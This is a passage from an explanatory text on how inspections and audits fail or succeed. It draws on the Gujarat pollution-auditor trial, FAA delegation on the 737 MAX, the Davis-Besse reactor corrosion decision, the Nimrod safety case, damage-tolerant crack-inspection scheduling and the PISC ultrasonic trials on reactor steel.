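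### A trial of independent auditors

An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat directly measured how often independent inspectors do better than dependent ones. Accident investigations can't measure this, though they can show that a dependent inspector missed something.

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Despite these rules, regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile factory, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000.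 At the lower price, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system, in which:

- the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random
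- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit
- engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks
- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched these back-checks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked factories that had stayed in the old system, without warning their auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for soot and other airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Auditors had reported 73% of the factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose a number there, because it passes without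 looking suspiciously good.

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. The table combines the researchers' estimates to show how reliable a clean reading was in each system. The last row is a minimum and assumes the back-checks were correct.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
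| Readings over the limit, according to back-checks | 44% | 38% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Chance that a reading reported as clean was really over the limit | 34% | 8% |

In the old system, a clean reading lowered the chance of a violation only from 44% to 34%, so the regulator learned very little from it.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the difference. Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, because they introduced them as a package and thought some would be useless alone. Random assignment, for example, would not help much if auditors were still paid too little to take measurements. Two results give hints about individual changes. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began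 to affect pay. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at factories in the old system, presumably because they realised that someone might check them there as well. A recent back-check made no such difference at factories in the new system, where auditors already expected checks.

The factories also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, puts the fall at 28%. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few factories in the old system had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped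 the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell by almost half, to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide, using software so that neither factories nor officials can choose the auditor.

This is strong evidence that how inspectors are hired and paid can matter more than their skill. It is harder to know how far the result extends. Pollution readings are relatively easy to recheck, because a second team can sample the same pipe. Nobody could have checked an engineer's judgement about MCAS so simply. The auditors in Gujarat were inventing numbers, whereas the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA seem mostly to have worked with incomplete information or under pressure from colleagues. Assigning inspectors at random and paying them centrally would remove that pressure but would not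 give them the missing information.

### Factories that know when inspectors are coming

In both systems, auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its pollution controls for the day. Only the back-checks were unannounced.

The American drug regulator, the FDA, has had the same problem abroad. It usually inspects factories in the United States without warning. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FDA generally announced foreign inspections, up to 12 weeks ahead. Investigators abroad also often relied on the factory's staff to translate, which gave the company some control over what they heard as well as what they saw.

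Advance notice helps a company hide some faults more than others. Twelve weeks is long enough to clean a room, rewrite a logbook or coach the staff, but probably not to rebuild a ventilation system. A clean result from an announced visit is therefore better evidence about the building than about how people work in it on an ordinary day. Regulators have practical reasons to give notice, since investigators may need visas, and a surprise visit is wasted if the factory is not making the drug that week.

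In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced inspections abroad. It said it makes about 12,000 inspections a year in the United States and 3,000 in other countries, across all the products it regulates. It also said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in the foreign inspections, even though the companies had been able to prepare. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of advance notice, because foreign factories may be worse on average or the FDA may choose riskier ones to visit. But notice would normally make factories look better, so the real difference may be larger than the FDA reported.

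Surprise visits also can't make up for missed inspections, because a factory that nobody has visited for years still has its last grade on record. In 2024 GAO reported that the FDA had carried out more than a third fewer drug factory inspections in the 2023 financial year than in 2019, before the pandemic, and that it was struggling to keep experienced investigators.

### The case for delegation

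A manufacturer's engineers know its designs better than anyone else. This is the main argument against having regulators do all the work themselves, even if dependence distorts inspections. The Joint Authorities Technical Review points out that most aviation authorities delegate work, partly to gain access to this expertise. Its panel thought that, with adequate oversight, even extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe.

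The history of MCAS partly supports this view. In December 2015, a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA asked in an email whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS malfunction. Six months later, an adviser to the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA asked what would happen if the sensor gave a faulty reading, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Both crashes showed that this answer was wrong, but the questions were the right ones, and people needed to know the system well to ask them. The FAA's own engineers, some of whom had little experience with the technology, might not have thought of them. But a more independent inspector might have insisted on a test instead of accepting a colleague's reply.

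Regulators also have limited staff. If the FAA had kept all 91 certification plans without hiring more engineers, it would have had to review each one less thoroughly. Delegating routine work can free experts to review the parts of a design that are new or dangerous. This only works if the regulator knows which parts those are, and for the MAX the FAA relied largely on Boeing to identify them. A regulator that delegates most of its inspections therefore needs its own way to find out what has changed.

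Aviation's safety record shows that delegating inspections to manufacturers does not make flying generally dangerous. When the panel reported in 2019, the worldwide average over five years was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and US airlines had lost one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. But the record is much weaker evidence that delegated inspections are as good as independent ones. Crashes are rare and depend on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control as well as certification, and there is no comparable group of airliners that regulators certified without manufacturers' help.

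An inspector can sometimes be both independent and expert. The engineers who did the back-checks in Gujarat knew as much about sampling as the auditors did, and never competed with them for work. The regulator could have left most of the auditing to private firms and still learned how accurate they were from the 20% of readings that someone else repeated. Few people outside the manufacturer and its competitors know enough to inspect a new airliner, so the regulator has to employ such experts itself. The panel therefore recommended that the FAA review whether it had enough experienced engineers, and make sure that Boeing's delegated staff could talk to them without fear of punishment.

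Aviation could also produce better evidence than it has. FAA and Boeing staff now do the final check in alternate weeks, so they examine very similar aircraft from the same production lines. If both groups recorded their findings in the same way, the FAA could compare how many faults each reported. It could also have a third team re-examine a random sample of the aircraft to see what each group had missed.

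## How an incomplete inspection became permission to continue

Even a skilled, honest and independent inspector hands over an incomplete result, and someone else has to decide what to do with it. Officials who thought the reactor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio was probably leaking let it run for another seven weeks. Britain's Ministry of Defence accepted a safety analysis of an aircraft as finished when many of the hazards in it were still unresolved.

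### The part of the lid that nobody could see

The core of Davis-Besse's pressurised water reactor sits in a steel vessel full of very hot water. The vessel's lid, called the head, was a carbon steel dome 18 feet across and 6.6 inches thick, with a thin stainless steel lining on the inside. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles ran through it, most of them for the control rods. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Dry boric acid hardly affects steel, but in tests a concentrated solution ate into carbon steel at about four inches a year. The outside of the head had no lining, so acid leaking from a cracked nozzle could reach the carbon steel.

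A metal structure enclosed the nozzles above the head, and insulation lay about two inches above the top of the head. Staff inspected the head by pushing a video camera through 18 five-by-seven-inch openings, called mouse-holes, around the base of the structure. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* cites an engineer's 1996 estimate that staff could inspect only 50–60% of the head this way. The part they could not inspect was mainly the centre. American rules did not require operators to remove the insulation, so an inspection could meet the rules without covering every nozzle. France had required operators to remove the insulation at every refuelling since the early 1990s, after a nozzle cracked at one of its reactors.

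In 1990 staff at Davis-Besse proposed cutting larger openings. The plant cancelled the plan in 1992 on the grounds that powerful cameras made the openings unnecessary and that workers had cleaned the head successfully at the last three refuellings. Nobody could check whether the cleaning had worked in the area the cameras did not reach. Staff proposed the openings again in 1994, and managers put them off at least 11 times.

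### Explanations for the acid and the rust

Staff found boric acid on the head at each refuelling from 1996 to 2000. In 1996 most of it was a light dusting, with some rust-coloured deposits at one nozzle. In 1998 much more of it was red or brown. By 2000 the people filming the inspection talked about "mountains" of it, and in places it filled the gap below the insulation and blocked the camera.

The engineers blamed leaks from flanges (bolted joints above the insulation), which had often leaked before. This was a reasonable first guess, but staff found no leaking flanges in 1996 and only minor leaks in 1998, while the deposits kept growing. They explained the colour by assuming that the deposits were old. They had good reason to suspect rust instead, because in 1998 boric acid had corroded the nuts on a valve at the same plant and dissolved one completely. In May 2001 a Davis-Besse engineer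 presented the lessons of that incident at an industry workshop, including that staff had not recognised red or brown deposits as a sign of major metal loss.

There were other signs elsewhere in the building. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the rate at which water escaped from unidentified places rose in 1998 from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8, mostly because of a relief valve. After workers repaired the valve in 1999, the rate stayed between 0.15 and 0.25, below the legal limit of one gallon a minute. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, later estimated that the nozzle responsible for most of the damage had leaked at only a fortieth of that limit.

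Boric acid also clogged the building's air coolers, which staff cleaned 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. It clogged the filters of the radiation monitors that the plant used to detect leaks, and in 1999 a laboratory found fine particles of rust in those filters. FirstEnergy moved the sampling points, installed extra air filters to protect the monitors, and got the NRC to relax the rule on how many had to be working. The NRC task force read three internal reports on the problem. Staff had not considered in any of the reports that the monitors might be detecting a leak from the reactor vessel or its nozzles.

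During the 2000 refuelling, workers washed the head with pressurised hot water. They took the equipment away after one day without consulting the engineer who led the job, and the head went back to the vessel that same day, on schedule. Deposits remained near the centre, but the work order recorded that the job had gone "without deviations". The plant's quality auditors then praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in ensuring that the head was thoroughly clean. The auditors had read a written report but had not looked at the head, the cleaning or the videotapes. A manager who relied on the audit would have thought that staff had cleaned the whole head, and might also have thought that they had inspected all of it.

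### Nothing but green ratings

NRC inspectors based at the plant knew about the leak rate, the rust and the clogged filters. The agency's 1999 inspection reports called the rust a "distraction to plant personnel". A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of the inspectors photographs of rust-coloured acid on the head in 2000. The inspector could not remember them, but told GAO that he would not have thought them significant and would have expected the company to clean the head before restarting.

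In April 2000 the NRC began to grade plants by colour, from green for very low safety significance to red for the most serious problems. Davis-Besse received only green ratings until staff discovered the damage in 2002. The leak-rate indicator stayed green for leaks of up to half a gallon a minute, 20 times FirstEnergy's later estimate for the damaging leak. The new system also restricted inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance. Reports from 1999 had discussed the leak and the filters, but later ones did not.

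The green ratings correctly summarised what inspectors had formally found. But the NRC also used a plant's record to decide how closely to inspect it, so a lack of past findings made new ones less likely. Because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer, the NRC inspected Davis-Besse less and discussed it less. The regional office was also short of staff and busy with plants that had worse records.

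### From a shutdown order to a compromise

In spring 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. A crack along the length of a nozzle causes a leak, but one running around the nozzle can eventually break it off. The pressure would then eject the nozzle, and cooling water would escape through the hole left in the head.

In August the NRC wrote to the operators of the 12 reactors where such cracks were known or most likely. It asked them to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why running without an inspection was safe. Two operators said they would need longer. One, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002.

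NRC staff thought that Davis-Besse was probably leaking already. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles. FirstEnergy had not recently inspected all of Davis-Besse's nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so its staff borrowed five safety principles from the guidance on changes to operating licences. In September they concluded that FirstEnergy's plan met only one of the five, and they drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year.

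In late November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the agency's commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade it not to issue the order. FirstEnergy replied the next day with an offer to:

- shut down by 16 February 2002
- lower the water temperature from 605 to 598 °F, to slow any cracking
- assign an operator to start the emergency cooling if a nozzle failed.

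One NRC official called the measures "window dressing", because such a small change in temperature would hardly affect cracks in seven weeks. NRC staff did think a dedicated operator would help, but later learned that FirstEnergy had planned to give the task to someone with other duties. Managers asked the staff whether they were worried about running until February. Some were, but none of them said the cracks were likely to be bad enough to eject a nozzle. The NRC accepted the offer within days.

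Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February. Workers cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head and found three cracked nozzles, consistent with what NRC staff had predicted. In early March, workers were withdrawing a machine they had used to repair one of the cracked nozzles when the nozzle tipped sideways. Acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the full thickness of the carbon steel that should have held the nozzle in place, and only the steel's lining was holding back the water. The lining was less than a third of an inch thick, and it had bulged slightly and started to crack.

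The damage had gone unnoticed for at least four years. The NRC later estimated that the head would have lasted another two to 13 months. If it had given way and the backup cooling had also failed, the core would probably have melted. Repairs and replacement power during the two-year shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. NRC staff had judged the cracks correctly, but their analysis did not include the corrosion.

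### The risk estimate

The NRC's estimate of the risk had two factors. Its staff put the frequency with which a nozzle would fail and cause a serious loss of cooling water at 2 × 10⁻² a year, or one in 50. FirstEnergy supplied the probability that such an accident would damage the core, 2.7 × 10⁻³, or about one in 370. Multiplying the two gives the extra risk from the nozzles:

2 × 10⁻² × 2.7 × 10⁻³ = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about one in 18,500

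The plant's baseline estimate for core damage was between 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year, so the nozzles roughly doubled the risk. Under the guidance on licence changes, the NRC would generally refuse any change that added 10⁻⁵ a year or more to the risk of core damage. The estimated increase from the nozzles was more than five times that figure.

The delay lasted only 47 days, and scaling the annual figure of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ to that period gives about 7 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC's figure was 5 × 10⁻⁶ because, according to GAO, it treated seven weeks as a tenth of a year, which gives 5.4 × 10⁻⁶, and then rounded down "to account for uncertainties". Uncertainty is normally a reason to assume more risk, but the difference is too small to matter. Both 7 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ are at least ten times the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ suggested in the NRC's guidance for relaxing technical requirements. The NRC objected that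 this guidance was not directly relevant, although one of its officials had cited it to GAO in defence of the decision.

In 2004 the NRC also argued that its estimate had been within the yearly limit. It reasoned that the extra risk would last seven weeks and then drop to zero, so the average over the year was only about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Three engineering professors who advised GAO compared this to a driver who does 100 miles an hour for a tenth of the time, leaves the car in the garage for the rest, and claims an average speed of ten. GAO found no evidence that anyone at the NRC had calculated the yearly average before February 2004.

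The NRC was right that seven weeks are less dangerous than a year, but a yearly limit means little if analysts can choose the period over which they average a risk. The professors reckoned that averaging the risk from those seven weeks over ten years would have made it look negligible.

More seriously, the estimate left out corrosion. NRC staff assumed that water escaping through a crack would turn to steam and leave dry, harmless crystals. The professors said the staff should have expected some of the acid in the water to stay wet under the dry crust and become more concentrated as the water evaporated. The NRC replied that it had not anticipated such extensive corrosion. An internal memo from 1994 had accepted that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head, but concluded that this would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous, which was reassuring only if someone knew when the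 leak had started.

Leaving out corrosion amounted to assuming it had no chance of causing a failure, and a rough calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose the staff had allowed a one-in-ten chance that the head had a cavity like the one later found, and had expected a head in that condition to fail about once a year. That would have added 0.1 failures a year to the 0.02 expected from nozzles. With the same chance of core damage per failure, the estimated frequency of core damage would have been 0.12 × 2.7 × 10⁻³, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, six times the NRC's figure. Nobody could have said in 2001 that one in ten was the right number.

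The NRC also gave no range for its estimate. The professors thought a proper range would have been so wide that the estimate's value would be questionable. Suppose, again for illustration, that engineers had been 90% sure that the frequency of nozzle failure was within a factor of ten of one in 50. The extra risk of core damage would then range from 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or from about half to 54 times the limit.

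The average of such a range is also higher than its middle value, because an estimate that is ten times too low is off by much more in absolute terms than one that is ten times too high. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with standard deviation σ, the average is e^(σ²/2) times the middle value. Here σ is ln 10 / 1.645, or 1.4, so the average would be 2.7 times the NRC's figure.

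It is unclear how much the estimate influenced the decision. Some officials told GAO they had accepted the February date largely because of it. One said he had ignored it, and another had favoured the shutdown order because he thought the data were too poor. The NRC did not document the meeting where it made the decision, and it sent FirstEnergy its reasons a year later.

### Proof that only a shutdown could supply

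A reactor must shut down within 36 hours if its operator finds any leak through the vessel or nozzles. The NRC thought Davis-Besse was probably breaking this rule, but decided it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown on those grounds. The proof could come only from inspecting the head, which nobody could do while the reactor was running. GAO calls this a "Catch-22". The draft order avoided the problem by citing a potentially hazardous condition instead, but the NRC had no standard for how much evidence such an order required.

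The indirect evidence was fairly strong, because all six other reactors of this make had leaking nozzles. If only 60% of such reactors had leaking nozzles, the chance of finding them in all six would be 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. One could therefore be 95% confident that the true share was at least 60%, provided that the seven reactors were alike in the ways that mattered.

In August the NRC had asked operators either to inspect or to show that they could safely do without an inspection. By December, in effect, the NRC had to prove that a shutdown was necessary. This requirement protects companies from expensive false alarms. Replacement power during an ordinary 42-day refuelling at Davis-Besse cost about $23 million. But it also means that the regulator has less evidence for a shutdown when a company has inspected less.

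GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant. The NRC replied that its rules already covered the vast majority of situations, and that in the rare remaining cases its most senior managers decide after consulting experts. It also stressed that it has to rely heavily on companies to provide complete and accurate information, as the law requires. With better information about FirstEnergy's past inspections, it said, it might have discovered the damage some months sooner. GAO answered that NRC staff already had some of this information and could have asked for the rest. Given what the agency knew at the time, GAO did "not necessarily question" the decision itself, but it criticised how the NRC had reached it.

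### An unfinished safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand province, Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he said the fire started when leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

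The Nimrod had a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The defence company BAE Systems drew it up with a project team from the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

According to a summary of his findings, Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the danger of a fire around the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified, so the two groups overlapped and the unfinished share was between 40% and 70%. Nevertheless, at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign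 it off.

Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the ministry accepted the work with little review or challenge. Haddon-Cave found it unfortunate that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". Two obvious questions were how many hazards were still open and whether any could destroy the aircraft.

The NRC's analysis of Davis-Besse did not include the corrosion, but BAE's analysts had listed the fire hazard and correctly marked it "Open". The mistake was to treat the delivery of the safety case as proof that the aircraft was safe, even though the document showed that much of the argument was missing.

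Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed, among other things, a new approach to safety cases in *Nimrod Review*, a statement he issued that December.

### Did the inspections cause the confidence?

In both cases, a dangerous system stayed in use after an incomplete inspection, but that does not prove that the inspection misled anyone. The people in charge might have carried on whatever the inspectors reported, because stopping was expensive. Or they may have been confident for some other reason, such as a mistaken belief about corrosion. A useful test is whether they would have been more cautious without any inspection.

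The inspection before Davis-Besse restarted in 2000 had found a great deal of acid, so the plant's managers could hardly have been reassured by a clean result. A manager told the NRC task force that the schedule was a factor in the decision to stop cleaning. Staff also believed that dry acid on a hot surface was harmless. The evidence supports both explanations, and they probably reinforced each other, since it is easier to keep to a schedule when the remaining work seems unimportant.

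False assurance better explains what the NRC did before 2001. Its inspectors assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the head, and the agency looked less closely because it had a good opinion of the company. That opinion rested partly on earlier inspections that had never covered the whole head. The NRC's confidence was only part of the reason, since staff shortages would have limited its inspections anyway.

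By December 2001 the NRC was much more sceptical. It judged FirstEnergy's records of the 1998 and 2000 inspections too poor to count in its risk estimate, which raised the estimate. It gave credit for the 1996 inspection, which deserved little. If the chance of a leak in 1996 had been 50%, a flawless inspection that covered 55% of the possible places and found no leak would have lowered it only to 31%, and a leak could have started at any time in the five years since. But the NRC's main reasons for accepting the delay seem to have been the small cracks found at other plants and its own estimates of how fast cracks grow, so too much faith in FirstEnergy's inspections was at most a small part of the decision.

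Cost may have been a larger part of the decision, though nobody has proved it. The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2002 that the decision was driven largely by a desire to spare FirstEnergy the expense of an early shutdown. The NRC disputed this, and GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute the NRC's position. In the late November negotiations, the NRC invited the company to talk it out of the order. That fits the inspector general's account, but it also fits an agency that sincerely thought the risk was small and wanted a reasonable compromise.

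The evidence that an incomplete analysis misled people is stronger for the Nimrod, because the ministry signed off the safety case under a false impression of what it contained. Haddon-Cave also found that BAE had rushed the work and cut corners, which explains why the analysis was bad but not why the ministry accepted it. However, the design flaws had existed for decades before the fire, and the ministry may have trusted the aircraft mainly because it had flown for so long. If so, the safety case did its harm by failing to correct a belief that people already held.

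Of the earlier cases, the Mihama plant in Japan has the clearest link between inspection and confidence. Its owner cited the plant's many pipe measurements as a reason for a more economical inspection standard. The MD-11 cargo aircraft is a counterexample, because Boeing postponed detailed inspections of the aircraft's engine mounts on the basis of a fatigue-life calculation rather than a clean inspection.

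These cases don't show how often incomplete inspections lead to bad decisions. Investigators studied them because something had gone badly wrong, and they knew which warnings had mattered. The NRC makes about 1,500 licensing decisions a year, and hardly any receive this kind of scrutiny. Even the Davis-Besse investigators could not fully reconstruct the NRC's decision. If the NRC had recorded in December 2001 how much weight it gave each inspection, the risk estimate and the cost of a shutdown, GAO could have checked the inspector general's conclusion against that record.

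## How engineers made incomplete inspection dependable

No inspection covers everything, yet airlines and nuclear plants rely on inspections every day, and nearly all of their aircraft and reactors run safely. Accident reports can show how an inspection fails, but they can't show how often inspections fail.

Suppose inspectors check 100,000 aircraft parts, 1,000 of which are cracked, and find 900 of the cracks. Of the 100 cracked parts they pass, ten later break in flight. Investigators will find a missed crack in all ten accidents. If the inspectors had found only 500 of the cracks, there would be about 50 accidents, and investigators would again find a missed crack in every one. Each accident would look the same whether the probability of detection was 90% or 50%. To tell which it was, investigators would also need to count the cracks that inspectors found and the missed cracks that did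 no harm.

A good safety record can mislead in the opposite direction. In the example, 90 of the 100 missed cracks never cause an accident, and a fleet with sturdy parts might have no accidents even if its inspectors were very poor at finding cracks. Engineers therefore needed trials on known faults, as well as ways to keep aircraft and reactors safe when inspectors miss something.

### Planning for a missed crack

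Engineers who design for damage tolerance assume that every critical part has a crack that inspectors missed. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) describes how NASA does this for spacecraft. Engineers take the largest flaw that most qualified inspectors might miss, assume that the part has one in the worst place and orientation, and calculate whether the part will last.

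For an aircraft that mechanics can inspect again and again, engineers also use the calculation to schedule the inspections:

1. They choose the shortest crack that inspectors find reliably, often a90/95.
2. They calculate how long a crack the part can withstand before it breaks.
3. They calculate how many flights the crack needs to grow from the first length to the second.
4. They schedule several inspections within that number of flights.

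A common formula for the third step gives the growth of a crack per flight:

da/dN = C(Δσ√(πa))^m

Here a is the length of the crack, N is the number of flights, and Δσ is the range of stress the part goes through on each flight. Engineers measure C and m for each metal in a laboratory, and m is often around 3. Longer cracks grow faster, and if m is 3, each doubling in length takes about 71% as many flights as the one before.

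Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors can reliably find a 6 mm crack and that the part breaks when the crack reaches 48 mm. The crack takes 4,000 flights to grow from 6 to 12 mm, about 2,800 more to reach 24 mm, and about 2,000 more to reach 48 mm, so the part breaks about 8,800 flights after the crack reaches 6 mm. Engineers schedule an inspection every 2,500 flights. Even if the crack reaches 6 mm just after an inspection, inspectors get three chances to find it before the part breaks. The table shows the crack's length at each inspection. The last column gives the probability of detection (POD) for a crack of that length in the Air Force's "Have Cracks, Will Travel" study, for inspectors using eddy currents on a wing.

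| Flights after the crack reaches 6 mm | Crack length | POD in the Air Force study |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 9 mm | 69% |
| 5,000 | 15 mm | 84% |
| 7,500 | 30 mm | 94% |

Engineers assume that inspectors find at least 90% of cracks longer than 6 mm. If that is right, and each miss is independent of the others, inspectors will miss such a crack three times in a row at most 0.1% of the time. The Air Force's inspectors were much worse at finding short cracks, but on the same assumption of independence, they would still miss such a crack all three times only about 0.3% of the time. Damage tolerance can therefore work with fairly mediocre inspectors.

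There is less room for error in the estimated speed of crack growth. Because growth depends on the cube of the stress in this example, cracks grow twice as fast in parts that bear 26% more stress than expected. The part then breaks after 4,400 flights, and inspectors may get only one chance to find the crack. Finding cracks earlier helps a lot, because they are small for most of the time they take to grow. If inspectors could reliably find a 3 mm crack, they would have about 5,700 more flights in which to find it, while making the part able to withstand a 96 mm crack would add only 1,400.

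The first step can also go wrong without anyone noticing. NASA took some of its standard flaw sizes from a 1973 study of 420 cracks in aluminium specimens. The researchers had etched the specimens with chemicals, which made many of the cracks visible to the naked eye. They included no uncracked specimens, and they lumped deep and shallow cracks together to get large enough groups. When Parker and colleagues at NASA reanalysed the data in 2022, they concluded that many of the standard sizes were too small, so inspectors might miss larger flaws than engineers had assumed. They also reported, though, that many NASA programmes had used the sizes successfully for five decades. Other safety margins probably made up for the error, so those successes were poor evidence that the flaw sizes were right.

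### Inspections that fail together

If three independent inspections each have a POD of 70%, all three will miss a crack with a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. But misses can share a cause, in which case the inspections are not independent. Some cracks are so tightly closed that a given method can hardly detect them, so repeating the inspection with that method barely improves the chance of finding them.

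Suppose that a share s of cracks is undetectable with the method, and that inspectors find each of the others with probability d. The overall POD of a single inspection is (1 − s)d. After n inspections, the chance that a crack is still undiscovered is:

s + (1 − s)(1 − d)^n

The table keeps the overall POD at 70% and varies only the share of undetectable cracks.

| Cracks the method cannot detect | Missed by one inspection | Missed by three | Missed by six |
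|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2.7% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 30% | 11% | 10% |
| 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If only one inspector examined each crack in a trial, the POD would be 70% for every row. Engineers can tell the rows apart only if several inspectors examine the same cracks. Engineers did this in the Air Force study, and the inspectors found some cracks much more often than others of almost the same length. The 0.3% in the damage tolerance example is therefore too optimistic for real inspectors.

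Changing the method helps more than repeating it. If eddy currents can't detect 20% of cracks, replacing one of the three inspections with a different method that has a 70% chance of finding any given crack lowers the share missed from 20% to 6.4%. Having a different person analyze the data can also help if the first one misread the signal. The NRC notes that independent reviewers of recorded ultrasonic data have found signs of flaws that the first analysts missed. Reviewers can't find a crack where the probe never went, although the recording may show them that it didn't cover that area.

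### The PISC trials on reactor steel

American reactor owners inspect their equipment under a code published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The code's first rules for inspecting working reactors, in 1970, specified in detail how to calibrate and move an ultrasonic probe, but nobody had tested how many cracks inspectors found that way. Engineers disagreed about how good ultrasound was, and Bush, in *Reliability of Nondestructive Examination*, a review for the NRC, thought that both sides exaggerated.

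The Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components (PISC), an international project, measured how well inspection teams found flaws in steel. In its first trial, in the late 1970s, teams following procedures based on the ASME code did rather badly, but overlapping flaws made the results hard to interpret. According to Crutzen's *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test*, 50 teams in 15 countries took part in the second trial, inspecting four large steel assemblies containing 120 flaws, most of them imitations of the damage that develops in service. Two of the assemblies included nozzles like those on real reactors. The assemblies travelled between teams for two and a half years, and then the organisers cut them up to check the results.

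The procedure made a large difference. Inspectors compare echoes with a reference level set using a steel block containing known reflectors. Under the usual ASME-type procedure, they ignored any echo weaker than 50% of that level. Teams that lowered the threshold to 20% found more flaws and correctly rejected more of the dangerous ones. However, inspectors using the lower threshold will also report harmless flaws, and a vessel that the factory accepted at 50% may contain many of them. Crutzen suggests using the lower threshold mainly where a crack would matter most, such as near the vessel's inner surface.

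Some teams got nearly perfect results with special procedures that combined standard and advanced techniques. Most of them took several weeks to process the data and had highly qualified scientists interpret it. But one team, which inspected reactors up to 20 times a year, scanned a nozzle assembly in less than an hour and still did well, which suggests that good inspection can be fast enough for a working plant.

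Teams often misjudged the size of the flaws they found. If those using special procedures had added just 3 to 6 mm to every size they reported, they would have rejected every dangerous flaw. No such allowance would have been enough for teams using ASME-type procedures, because they had missed some dangerous flaws entirely.

Smooth cracks with sharp edges matter most for a vessel's strength, but they were the hardest flaws to find. The usual calibration blocks contained reflectors more like bubbles and trapped slag, which return sound differently from cracks, so an inspector could set up the equipment correctly and still be badly prepared for a fatigue crack. Sending a second team with the same kind of block would not have solved this problem. Using a different beam angle could, because beams at 45 and 70 degrees tended to find different flaws. When analysts later combined the recorded results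 from just those two angles, the combination did about as well as one from a larger set of probes.

Crutzen adds that some teams, used to artificial flaws with simple shapes, often did not believe what their own instruments showed. The trial also had limits. Most teams worked in laboratories, and inspectors in a hot, cramped and radioactive building would probably have done worse. Many teams moved the probe by hand, although the organisers had hoped for more automatic scanning. Most of the flaws were artificial, though the smooth ones gave echoes similar to those of real fatigue cracks.

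### Making inspectors prove what they can find

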